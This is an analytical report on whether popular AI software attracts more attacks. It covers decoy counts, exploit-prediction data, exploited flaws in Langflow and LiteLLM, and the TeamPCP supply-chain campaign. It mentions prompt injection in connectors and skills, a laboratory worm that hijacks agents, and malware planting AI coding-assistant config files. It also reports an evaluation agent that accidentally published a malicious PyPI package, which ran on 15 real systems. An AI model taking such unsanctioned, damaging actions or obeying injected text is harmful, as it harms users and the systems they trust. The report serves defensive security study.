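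Flaws can persist when developers adapt a model. Only four of the 24 descendants of the popular sentiment classifier had switched to a safer file format. The original flaw may also affect the other 20, which a scan of the original model would not find.

The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components in newer layers, including connectors and agent skills, between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Prompt injection or similar manipulation of tools appeared in 22% of the connectors the company flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. Malicious code that runs during installation appeared in 16% of the flagged connectors and none of the flagged skills. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss many harmful skills.

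These are percentages of the flagged components, and the article doesn't give the total. The 26% of flagged skills that contained manipulation of this kind could be 26 skills or 2,600. The survey therefore provides some evidence of which methods attackers use, but not of how likely a user is to install a malicious skill. Ox Security also sells security products, and other researchers would need its list of flagged items to check its judgement.

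The survey found that about 67% of connectors ran on the publisher's own servers, where outsiders can't verify the code.

### Do attempts rise in proportion to deployment?

The number of exposed Ollama servers rose by 53% during the year that Xu and colleagues studied. Total attempts would also have risen by 53% if attempts per server had stayed the same, and would have more than doubled if attempts per server had risen in proportion to the number of servers.

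To distinguish the two, researchers need the installed base and the number of attempts on at least two dates, measured the same way each time. The available studies don't provide this. Daily scans of Ollama servers ended in February 2026, before the academic decoys with published dates began running. GreyNoise's figures overlap in time with the scans, but they count sessions rather than requests and cover only one short period. Comparing GreyNoise's decoys with those of Elzer and colleagues would not separate any change over time from differences in location, design and counting.

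Two decoys in the same study can differ by a factor of eight, so comparing one decoy with another could not reveal a 53% increase. Random variation between senders can distort even a single decoy's count. Without the two busiest addresses, GreyNoise would have recorded about 10,900 sessions instead of 91,403. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that attacks on AI servers had increased eightfold, when neither the number of targets nor the number of attackers had changed much.

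OpenClaw should be a better test because its installed base grew about twentyfold in a week. If attackers had responded immediately, attempts to find it should have risen sharply in early February. The SANS decoy first recorded searches for it on 10 March, almost six weeks later, and saw the most activity on 3 April. This could mean that attackers take weeks to add new software to their tools. But the data come from only one decoy, which didn't imitate OpenClaw, and its 52 requests include searches for other AI products.

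The choice of denominator can also change the result. If attackers made a million attempts on Ollama servers during the year, dividing by the average number of servers online (13,254) would give about 75 attempts per server, while dividing by all the addresses seen during the year would give fewer than seven. The rate could therefore seem to fall only because a later study used the cumulative count of addresses. When a security company reports only that attacks on AI systems have tripled, readers can't calculate a rate at all. There may be three times as many targets, attackers may be making three times as many attempts on each, or the company may have installed more sensors.

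Counting senders instead of requests would make the test more reliable. The two decoys with fixed answers received more than twice as many requests as the two adaptive ones, but the number of different addresses that contacted each pair was almost the same (1,799 and 1,859). One person can use many addresses, so the number of addresses isn't the number of attackers, but a single busy script affects it much less than it affects the number of requests. If the same decoys ran for several years alongside daily scans, researchers could see whether the number of hostile senders per decoy rises as the installed base grows.

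## Does popularity predict exploitation?

To tell from decoys whether attempts on a product increase as more people install it, researchers need counts from several dates. Without those counts, they can compare different products over the same period. They check whether attackers exploit publicly known flaws in widely used software more often, sooner or in greater volume, as the economic models predict.

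### How researchers learn which flaws attackers use

Most publicly known software flaws receive an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities to tell federal agencies what to fix first. The security company VulnCheck publishes a larger one. Researchers also use logs from intrusion-detection systems, which compare network traffic with descriptions of known attacks, called signatures.

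In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) count a vulnerability as "exploited" if there is any recorded attempt to exploit it, even if the attempt failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, their data partners recorded attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. On average, attackers tried to exploit each of these on about 520 different days.

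CISA's catalogue is far less complete. In December 2022, it contained only 5.9% of the nearly 8,000 vulnerabilities that the sensors had detected attackers trying to exploit. A vulnerability's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody exploits it. The sensors have gaps too, because they detect only attacks that match an existing signature and mostly monitor internet-facing systems. They also can't distinguish criminals from researchers. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers cause little of the activity but have no reliable way to check, and the decoy records in the previous section suggest that researchers' share can be large for AI servers.

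Published exploit code is a poor substitute for records of attacks. In Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, 6.5% of vulnerabilities published since 2017 had exploit code and 3.7% had recorded attacks, but only 1.3% had both. Nearly two thirds of the vulnerabilities with recorded attacks therefore had no known exploit code.

### What exploit prediction shows about vendors

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS's inputs include the software's vendor, the vulnerability's age and description, online mentions, and published exploit code. They don't include a direct measure of how widely the software is installed.

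The first version of EPSS is the easiest to interpret. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) used logistic regression on 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018. Sensors recorded attacks on 3.7% of them within a year of publication. The last column of the table converts the regression coefficients into odds ratios, which compare each vendor with vendors outside the list, holding the other features equal.

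| Vendor | Vulnerabilities | Share exploited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,333 | 21.2% | 11.5 |
| IBM | 1,202 | 7.2% | 7.9 |
| Adobe | 747 | 15.9% | 6.8 |
| HP | 308 | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| Apache | 354 | 9.3% | 3.0 |
| Google | 1,852 | 0.8% | 0.41 |
| Apple | 877 | 0.8% | 0.15 |

If a flaw lets a remote attacker run code and has four references in its CVE entry but no published exploit, the model estimates a 2.3% chance of exploitation within a year when the vendor is not on the list, 21% when it is Microsoft, 1.0% when it is Google and 0.3% when it is Apple.

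The Microsoft result fits the economic models, and the researchers attribute it partly to how common its products are. But Google and Apple also make some of the world's most widely used software. The researchers explain Google's low figure by its close involvement in the CVE process, which leads it to publish many more of its flaws. If Google had published a fifth as many and attackers had exploited the same ones, its share would have been about 4%, slightly above average. The researchers explain Apple's result by its closed platform and attackers' traditional lack of interest in it.

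A vendor's name is also a crude measure of popularity, since Microsoft sells little-used products as well as Windows. The researchers had some data on actual use from scans of corporate networks, but only 44% of the vulnerabilities ever turned up in them, either because companies didn't use the software or because the scanners couldn't detect the flaw.

The 2023 version of EPSS used more than 1,000 vendor labels because its developers suspected that exploitation follows market share or installed base. Published exploit code was the most influential group of features, and the number of references in the CVE entry was the most influential single feature. Both may depend on popularity, because people have more reason to write exploits for and articles about widely used software. If popularity leads to exploit code and exploit code leads to attacks, a model that holds exploit code constant will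 understate the effect of popularity.

Later versions of EPSS predict better but don't answer this question. Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS and sells support for it, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the version released in June 2026 scores 0.633 on a measure of accuracy, up from 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that EPSS still favours vulnerabilities that sensors commonly detect. If security companies write detection signatures for popular products first, those products will appear to suffer more attacks even when attackers treat all products alike.

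EPSS also does not estimate attack volume. Its training data record only whether anyone tried to exploit a vulnerability on a given day, so a day with one attempt is recorded the same way as a day with a million.

### Studies of timing and volume

Ransbotham (2010) compared the timing and volume of exploitation attempts against open-source and closed-source software, but did not compare popular with unpopular software. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he analysed 400 million alerts from two years of intrusion-detection logs, covering 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. Attempts against open-source flaws began about three days sooner than those against closed-source flaws, reached roughly 50% more of the target population, and were higher in volume.

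Openness and popularity are hard to separate in such data. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2010) objected that one widely exploited bug in WordPress, the popular program for running websites, could skew the whole result. He added that Microsoft bundles its patches, so attackers need an exploit for only one flaw in each bundle. Open-source projects fix flaws one at a time, which gives attackers a reason to exploit more of them. If Aitel is right, bundling lowers the share of Microsoft flaws that attackers exploit, which makes the 21.2% in the EPSS data more striking.

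Ransbotham also found that attacks were more likely and came sooner once a signature was available, and suggested that attackers learn from signatures. A simpler explanation for at least part of this finding is that the detection systems could not recognise an attack until they had a signature for it.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared vulnerabilities whose discoverers had published full details with those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the target population, particularly in periods when many other vulnerabilities became public, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. For example, if 1,000 attempts reached 150 companies instead of 100, more companies would be attacked, but the average for each would fall from ten attempts to under seven. A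 study of popularity would also have to measure timing, reach and volume separately, because popularity might affect only one or two of them.

### Why the share of exploited flaws can mislead

Allodi and Massacci concluded in 2014 that the real risk came from about 100 (0.2%) of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. The 6.4% in the EPSS data is 32 times as high, but it includes every vulnerability that somebody tried to exploit even once. Both figures can be right if a few vulnerabilities account for most attacks.

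Allodi later suggested that exploit kits, which are packages of exploits that criminals buy, cause this concentration. Many attackers use whichever exploits the kit's maker chose. If so, thousands of attacks on one popular program may result from a single decision, and researchers who treat each attack as independent evidence of what attackers prefer will be far too confident in their results.

The work-averse attackers described earlier also need only about one exploit per software version. If they find two products equally attractive and exploit one flaw in each, but researchers have disclosed five flaws in the first and 50 in the second, the share of disclosed flaws exploited is 20% for the first and 2% for the second. Popular software tends to attract more researchers, so a low share can hide attackers' preference for it. Measuring whether attackers exploit a product at all, and how often,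 avoids this problem.

The share of vulnerabilities that are exploited also varies among popular products. The security firm RiskSense analysed 54 major open-source projects and found weaponised exploit code for 89 of 2,694 vulnerabilities (3.3%), according to Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often*. The share was at least 10% in the most-targeted projects. Some of that difference may be chance, since the average project had fewer than two vulnerabilities with weaponised code. The figures also count exploit code, which often exists without any recorded attack.

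Another difficulty is that attackers care about how many copies are still vulnerable, not how many exist. A program with a million copies, 10% of them unpatched, offers 100,000 targets, while one with 50,000 copies, all unpatched, offers 50,000. Dumitraș (2015) noted that exploits can remain very effective after a patch is available, because updates have to close security holes quickly without breaking other software, and these goals conflict. In research that Jacobs and colleagues cite, the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities each month.

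The number of vulnerable copies of a shared library may be unknown. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) reports attacks in November 2026 on a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, a library used in old web applications. Attackers were probing for the flaw within about a week of its disclosure, and a patch is unlikely because nobody has updated the project for many years. A ranking of currently popular software would probably miss such a library, even if many organisations still run it.

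### Exploited flaws in AI software

CISA's catalogue now includes flaws in several AI programs. The table lists 2026 additions that government alerts and news reports describe, and there may be others. Each date is when CISA added the flaw, which can be long after the first attack.

| Software | Flaw | Added to the catalogue | First known exploitation | Available measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
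| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Late March | About 20 hours after disclosure | Nearly 1,000 organisations |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Early June | No figure | Nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Early August | No figure | As above |
| LiteLLM | A second flaw | Early September | No figure | As above |
| MONAI Label | CVE-2026-133968 | 23 November | Before disclosure | No figure |

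Langflow is a tool for building AI agents. The March flaw let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline* reports that attackers were using the flaw within about 20 hours of its disclosure, although nobody had published an exploit, and that they stole files containing access keys.

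Few operators could have patched within 20 hours. The 2019 EPSS paper by Jacobs and colleagues cites data in which the median time to fix a vulnerability was 100 days. If operators fix a constant share of the remaining vulnerable copies each day and reach half of all copies in 100 days, they will have fixed only 0.6% after 20 hours.

*CISA adds Langflow, Trend Micro bugs to KEV* gives the figure of nearly 1,000 organisations but doesn't explain who counted them. If that figure is roughly right, Langflow shows that attackers will respond quickly to a flaw in software with a fairly small installed base. An attacker who puts $500 of work into an exploit and compromises half of 1,000 targets breaks even if each compromise is worth $1. A stolen access key could easily be worth more.

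Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports 47,000 downloads of LiteLLM over three hours in March 2026. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so the number of installations could be far lower. The download figure therefore can't be compared with Langflow's count of organisations.

It is also unclear which programs to include. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists Kestra, which runs automated workflows, and Starlette, a toolkit for Python web services, alongside LiteLLM. AI systems use Kestra and Starlette, but so does other software.

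The attack on MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that attackers choose the most popular software. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, cites reports that attackers linked to China used AI agents to discover and exploit a flaw in the tool. The agents found it in 11 minutes, according to Amazon's account in Constantin (2026), *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. If flaws are this easy to find, even software with few installations would be worth attacking, as Murphy and Stone predicted. But MONAI Label often runs without any login, and a hospital's server may be valuable in itself, so this case doesn't show which factor mattered most.

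These entries cover only three products, too few to support any conclusion about popularity. Even if popularity had no effect, all three would come from the more popular half of AI software about one time in eight. A proper test would also need to include AI programs whose disclosed flaws nobody exploited, and to measure use the same way for every program.

### Why advisory counts don't fill the gap

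A security advisory is a notice in which a project announces a flaw. The security organisation OWASP tracks 53 projects related to AI agents. Help Net Security lists the five with the most advisories in its 2026 report: n8n with 57, Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11.

n8n, a workflow platform, has five times as many advisories as Roo-Code, a coding agent. Its code might have more flaws, but more researchers might also have examined it, or its maintainers might publish flaws that other projects fix without an announcement. A project with no advisories may be very secure, or nobody may have looked. Advisories also don't record attacks, so ranking these projects by advisory count would not show which ones attackers prefer.

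Evidence from ordinary software suggests that outside attention strongly affects how quickly people find flaws. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the time from a program's release to its first four disclosed vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software influenced it much more than properties of the software itself, such as its quality. *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software* (2018) also found support for a demand-based explanation of vulnerabilities in WordPress plug-ins.

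Even with perfect reporting, there would be too few disclosed flaws to test whether popularity predicts exploitation. If attackers exploited 3.7% of the flaws in less popular AI software and twice that share in popular software, researchers would need about 600 disclosed flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The five projects have 118 advisories between them. Researchers would need even more than 600 per group in practice, because flaws in the same product are not independent.

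### A comparison that could isolate popularity

Popularity is also hard to separate from other reasons to attack. Langflow, LiteLLM and MONAI Label all run on servers that attackers may be able to reach over a network. Attackers can find exposed servers by scanning, whatever the software's market share. The Langflow and MONAI Label flaws were easier to exploit because they required no login. Gateways such as LiteLLM often hold access keys, which makes them more valuable targets.

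Detection adds another bias. Of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, which often run on developers' own computers and read hostile text from files or web pages. A network sensor that looks for signatures would probably miss an attack carried in that text. The exploited-vulnerability catalogues may contain more AI servers than coding agents simply because attacks on servers are easier to detect.

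To reduce these problems, researchers could compare flaws of the same type in similar server programs, all exploitable without a login and disclosed at about the same time. They would count the exposed copies of each program before disclosure, run the same number of decoys for each, and write detection signatures for all the flaws on the same day. If decoys for programs with more exposed copies each received more attempts, from more distinct hostile senders, popularity would be a plausible cause. Researchers would have to exclude self-spreading attacks, because their volume rises with the number of infected machines even when no attacker prefers popular software.

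Shared code allows an even closer comparison, because the same flaw can occur in two products with different numbers of installations. *The Attack of the Clones* identified 80 such flaws but examined patching, not which product attackers tried first. If attackers had tried the more popular product first in 50 of the 80 cases, the probability of a result that uneven by chance would be about 3%. Researchers would also have to record how exposed each product is and what an attacker gains from it, since the products could differ in both. In AI software, a flaw in a common web toolkit such as Starlette could provide similar pairs of products, provided that attackers can reach the flaw in each one.

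## Incident reports: attacks through shared AI software

Exploitation records show which flaws attackers tried, but rarely how they chose their victims or how many systems they compromised at once. Investigations of single incidents can show both. The best-documented cases of 2026 are supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises a component to get into the systems of everyone who installs it.

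### How attackers reached LiteLLM

Users install LiteLLM, a gateway library that passes requests to many model providers, 15 to 20 million times in a normal week. Most get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public catalogue of software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions on PyPI that stole passwords and access keys. They had gained access through Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security.

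According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took an access token from Trivy's automated build system in late February. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to alter the add-ons that run it in other projects' build systems. They redirected 76 of one add-on's 77 version labels, so projects set to use an old version received the malicious code.

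According to *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's build system ran the security scanner Trivy without fixing which version to use. The system also ran all its steps in one shared environment and kept long-lived publishing keys there. A malicious version of Trivy could read the keys, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

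The attack on LiteLLM was part of a larger campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to a worm that was spreading by 20 March on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. The campaign then reached security tools from the company Checkmarx on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a telephony package, on 27 March. Each stage reused access or methods from the one before.

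### Downloads, stolen files and victims

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) estimated that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined the package, blocking it, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, and that the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The widely quoted figure of 47,000 downloads comes from Daniel Hnyk (2026) of FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM. Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes in a public dataset (Willison, 2026).

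Most of the disagreement is about how long the package was available. The download rates are fairly close, at about 780 a minute from PyPI's figures and about 1,020 from Hnyk's. Help Net Security published an account of nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours, which seems to combine the count for the shorter period with the length of the longer one. PyPI's timing deserves more weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine. It also received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload, so on the shorter timeline it would have blocked the package before anyone complained.

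Even 119,000 downloads is less than 1% of LiteLLM's usual weekly number. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations during the attack fetched the newest version automatically. Most of the others specified a version and so avoided the malicious ones. All these users depended on the same library, but they didn't all update at once, which protected many of them as product variety is supposed to. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) also used fixed versions, and the company says people using the image were unaffected.

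Users who installed LiteLLM indirectly, through other software, had less control. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which permitted the malicious versions. It discovered the attack when a connector in one engineer's code editor installed LiteLLM without being asked. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a bug that made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer, and at the rate PyPI measured, a full day would have brought about 1.1 million downloads.

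The number of victims is much harder to establish.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 15–20 million a week | Installations of any LiteLLM version |
| Malicious downloads | More than 119,000 (PyPI) or 46,996 (Hnyk) | Copies fetched, including repeated downloads by one organisation |
| Stolen archive | 433,909 files | Files in the attackers' collection |
| Identified owners | 2,488 corporate domains | Organisations linked to some of those files |
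| Police estimate | More than 1,000 organisations | Victims of the whole campaign, not only LiteLLM |

The archive appeared in August. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock matched 118,829 records from automated build systems to the 2,488 domains. That is about 48 records per domain, so the number of files greatly overstates the number of organisations. Many other files contain passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so the list of domains is probably incomplete.

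A second company, CloudSEK (2026), reported more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline count is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that the two companies probably analysed largely the same material, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. CloudSEK also says that an organisation's presence in the data doesn't prove a breach. Help Net Security quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that he had confirmed the data with several victims, which shows that the archive is real but not how many of the 2,488 organisations suffered a theft.

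Hudson Rock's chief technology officer attributed all the files to the roughly 40 minutes in which LiteLLM was malicious. The archive contains more than three times as many files as the number of downloads PyPI counted, so one file per download can't explain the total. One malicious version ran every time Python started, so a single installation may have sent several files. Some files may also come from the Trivy stage, since the altered Trivy add-ons copied the memory of build systems and many of the files are records from such systems.

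Quarantine stopped new downloads from PyPI but did not disable the stolen keys. LiteLLM told users to replace every credential on an affected machine. Missing one can allow another attack, as Aqua's experience in March showed. It happened again in October, when an unrevoked LiteLLM master key let attackers steal tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub and publish another malicious release on PyPI, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

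#### Was an autonomous bot responsible?

FutureSearch and Datadog both examined the code in the LiteLLM update and found a program that collected credentials, sent them to the attackers, installed a backdoor and tried to spread to other machines in the victim's server cluster. Neither describes an AI agent inside the program, although Help Net Security's earlier account said that people who updated LiteLLM installed an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw.

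Sources disagree about hackerbot-claw's part in the earlier attack on Trivy. According to Robert, hackerbot-claw was a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous research agent and targeted seven major projects in late February. Robert counts Trivy's stolen token among the campaign's results. BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* attributes the theft to another account, MegaGame10418, and argues that the hackerbot-claw campaign tested the token the next day. Its main evidence is that Trivy's service account created branches with the same emoji name that hackerbot-claw used.

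ramimac (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a record of the attacks by a researcher at the security company Wiz, rejects the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. It also blames MegaGame10418 for the theft and quotes Aqua's finding that the bot's behaviour differed from the other events. A branch name is easy to copy, so the evidence for the bot's involvement is thin. In any case, none of these accounts supports the claim that a bot went on to attack LiteLLM without human direction.

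### The package worms

Someone had to upload the malicious versions of LiteLLM, but the same campaign had already automated that step on npm. Its worm stole publishing keys from an infected machine, looked up which packages each key could change, and released infected versions of them all. Datadog initially counted 47 infected packages, 44 of which belonged to two publishers.

One stolen key can infect every package its owner controls, so the 47 packages may represent as few as five transmissions from one publisher to another. To estimate the reproduction number for an epidemic model, researchers should count publishers and find out which one infected which, but a list of infected packages doesn't provide either piece of information.

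Two larger waves followed in May and June 2026. According to SC Media, the first, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads. That total measures the packages' popularity, not how many machines ran the worm, because it includes clean copies downloaded before the attack. Confirmed victims outside the package catalogues are far fewer than the download count. OpenAI, for example, found two compromised employee devices and replaced its certificates after the attackers stole a limited amount of credential material.

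The second wave, Miasma, put backdoors in 32 of Red Hat's packages for cloud services and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. Disabling a repository is a precaution, so these may not all be separate compromises. Ramimac's record lists others also affected by the wider campaign, including the AI company Mistral, 323 packages from the AntV project and about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

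Some common checks, such as verifying a package's certificate of origin, did not protect users from the worm. According to ramimac, the attackers had gained control of a release system, so it issued genuine certificates that correctly identified the source of the malicious packages.

The malware also used the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. These files tell an assistant how to work on a project, and some can start programs. The laboratory worm AgentWorm hid in a similar place, but it first had to get a model to follow its instructions. The package worms were ordinary programs that could write to the files directly, so a model's resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped them. Several competing assistants were exposed because they all load settings from the project folder. SC Media says the files created opportunities for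 the malware to keep running but doesn't say how often it did so.

#### Why popular packages spread a worm faster

A package worm combines features of both kinds in the epidemic models. It travels through contacts, but popular packages have far more contacts than others. Suppose h machines with useful publishing keys install a publisher's infected packages each hour, the worm succeeds on a fraction q of them, and the packages stay available for T hours. If every key belongs to a different publisher,

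R = h × q × T.

With two such machines an hour (h), a 50% success rate (q) and 2.5 hours until removal, R is 2.5. Removal within an hour would bring R down to 1. For a package with ten times as many users, h would be about ten times as high, and defenders would have to remove the package within about six minutes to get the same result. These numbers are illustrative because no investigation has published h or q.

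PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example for three days. This delay would have avoided both LiteLLM's malicious versions and those of Telnyx, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. It also holds back urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them. The delay only helps if somebody finds the malware within those three days. A user who had installed LiteLLM's malicious release immediately was the one who found it, so if everyone waited, detection would depend on the researchers who scan new packages.

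A malicious upload can reach many more systems if the package already has users. In an accident during an evaluation, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI under an unregistered name from its setup instructions. SC Media reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. LiteLLM's malicious versions averaged about 47,000 downloads an hour. A download doesn't always infect a new system, but even if only one in 100 did, LiteLLM would have infected about 30 times as many systems in the same time.

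### Did the attackers prefer AI software?

Investigators attribute the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM to a group that calls itself TeamPCP. Aqua found the name in the malware and cautioned that someone else could have put it there, but considered the attribution plausible because the methods matched the group's earlier work. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) also links the group to Mini Shai-Hulud. That worm is easily confused with the original Shai-Hulud, which an unknown attacker released in 2025 and TeamPCP copied.

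Google's threat researchers track the group as UNC6780. In their report of 8 September 2026, summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, they write that the group mainly targets AI environments and the software they depend on. It collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. This is the most direct evidence that attackers deliberately select shared AI software. Selling credentials in bulk lets them profit without knowing how to exploit each victim.

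But the group may have attacked whatever its stolen keys opened and found AI credentials particularly easy to sell. The known victims fit this explanation too. Trivy scans all kinds of software, Telnyx handles telephone calls, and the first npm packages, judging by their names, were for insurance and billing. Ramimac's record also lists an earlier campaign by the group against Next.js, a common tool for building websites, with 59,000 compromises in 33 hours.

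Google offers another reason why so many of the victims are AI packages. There are now many more open-source packages for AI, and developers who work faster with AI assistants probably check what they install less carefully. In the basic formula, the number of targets N and the success rate p have both risen, so more AI projects would be compromised even if attackers had no preference for them.

The attackers' choices are clearest in what they did after the thefts. Wiz found that they used a standard tool to test which stolen keys still worked and began exploring the victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. In a case that Kudelski Security investigated, the attackers searched 24 storage areas and all 29 regions of a victim's Amazon cloud account. They had permission to create new accounts and keys there but did not.

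Herley pointed out that targeted attackers need to recognise valuable victims before spending effort on them. A malicious update avoids this problem because it collects information about thousands of organisations with almost no extra effort for each, and the attackers can choose among them afterwards. The attackers also needed few resources to begin. Help Net Security quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, who wrote that the group was not especially sophisticated but quickly used public exploits and other people's ideas.

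Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August. The police call them principal participants, and the two men face 14 charges between them (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The arrests may not end this kind of attack, because the worm's code is public and Google expects others to imitate it.

### Exposed Ray clusters

At least one campaign began without a stolen key, through Ray, a program that divides AI work among many computers. Ray's control interface accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it. Its developer, Anyscale, meant Ray to run only on a trusted network and disputed that this was a flaw, but many operators left the interface open to the internet.

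In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters since September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and keys. Oligo found thousands of exposed servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers needed only a list of addresses, not a new exploit or a supplier's credentials, so the campaign took very little setup work.

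Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025. By then, according to Oligo, more than 230,000 Ray servers were on the internet, and compromised clusters were searching for others to attack. The attackers removed rival mining programs and limited their own use of the processors to avoid notice. Both behaviors fit the economic models, in which easy victims attract several attackers and an attacker may gain more by taking less and staying hidden. GitLab and GitHub removed the accounts that supplied the malware, but the attackers opened new ones.

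The number of exposed systems grew enormously between the two reports, and the attack became self-spreading. This would be expected if a larger installed base attracts more effort from attackers. But there are only two observations, and the second group could build on what the first had published or shown to be profitable. Exposed systems also weren't necessarily compromised, and Oligo did not say how many clusters the second campaign had taken over in total.

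Oligo later linked TeamPCP to this activity through shared infrastructure. Ramimac's record lists the link as unproven and quotes Oligo's statement that it could not tell whether the groups were the same or cooperating. Aqua lists Ray control panels among TeamPCP's usual targets, so some overlap in method is likely even if the people differ.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

Attackers could reach agents through OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, without finding the agents' addresses. In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills there and identified 341 as malicious. Most were disguised as useful tools, many of them for cryptocurrency, with instructions to install an extra program that stole passwords.

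Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills, which made up 12% of the marketplace, to one campaign. If Koi is right, the number of malicious skills mainly reflects how easy it is to upload another copy, rather than the number of attackers. There would be at most seven campaigns behind the 341 skills.

Attackers were already filling the marketplace when Koi examined it, just after the week in which the number of exposed OpenClaw installations grew about twentyfold. The SANS decoy recorded no searches for OpenClaw until March. Sensors that detect only network scans would have missed the marketplace attackers' response to OpenClaw's popularity.

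A listed skill can do harm only once someone installs it, and Koi did not establish how many people had. AgentWorm's 82% success rate through a marketplace can't be used to estimate that number, because it applies to agents that had already received a recommendation from an infected one. ClawHub removed the reported skills and later began scanning new ones automatically.

Some attackers wait until a component has users before they make it malicious. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a connector for the Model Context Protocol whose publisher released 15 clean versions and then added a line that sent users' data elsewhere. A check of any of those 15 versions would have found nothing wrong. The case fits the prediction that an attacker may wait while the number of installations grows, although one example can't show how common the tactic is.

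### Widely shared flaws without known attacks

Incident reports include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they make shared software look more dangerous than it is on average. Considering equally widespread flaws that led to no known attack helps correct this bias.

In November 2025, Oligo disclosed a group of related flaws under the name ShadowMQ. Meta's Llama Stack had received data from other machines in an unsafe way that could let an attacker run code. Meta fixed this in October 2024, but Oligo found the same pattern in inference servers from several other makers, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied code from one project to the next, in one case with a comment that named its source. Because the code was copied, a list of each product's dependencies would not have shown that these seemingly separate products shared a flaw.

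Oligo reported no attacks that used the flaw. One likely reason is that the affected connections normally carry traffic between an operator's own machines. Oligo found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet, but not all belonged to AI servers. Projects that had copied the flawed code did not automatically receive the fix. When Oligo published its findings, some projects had patched the code, SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

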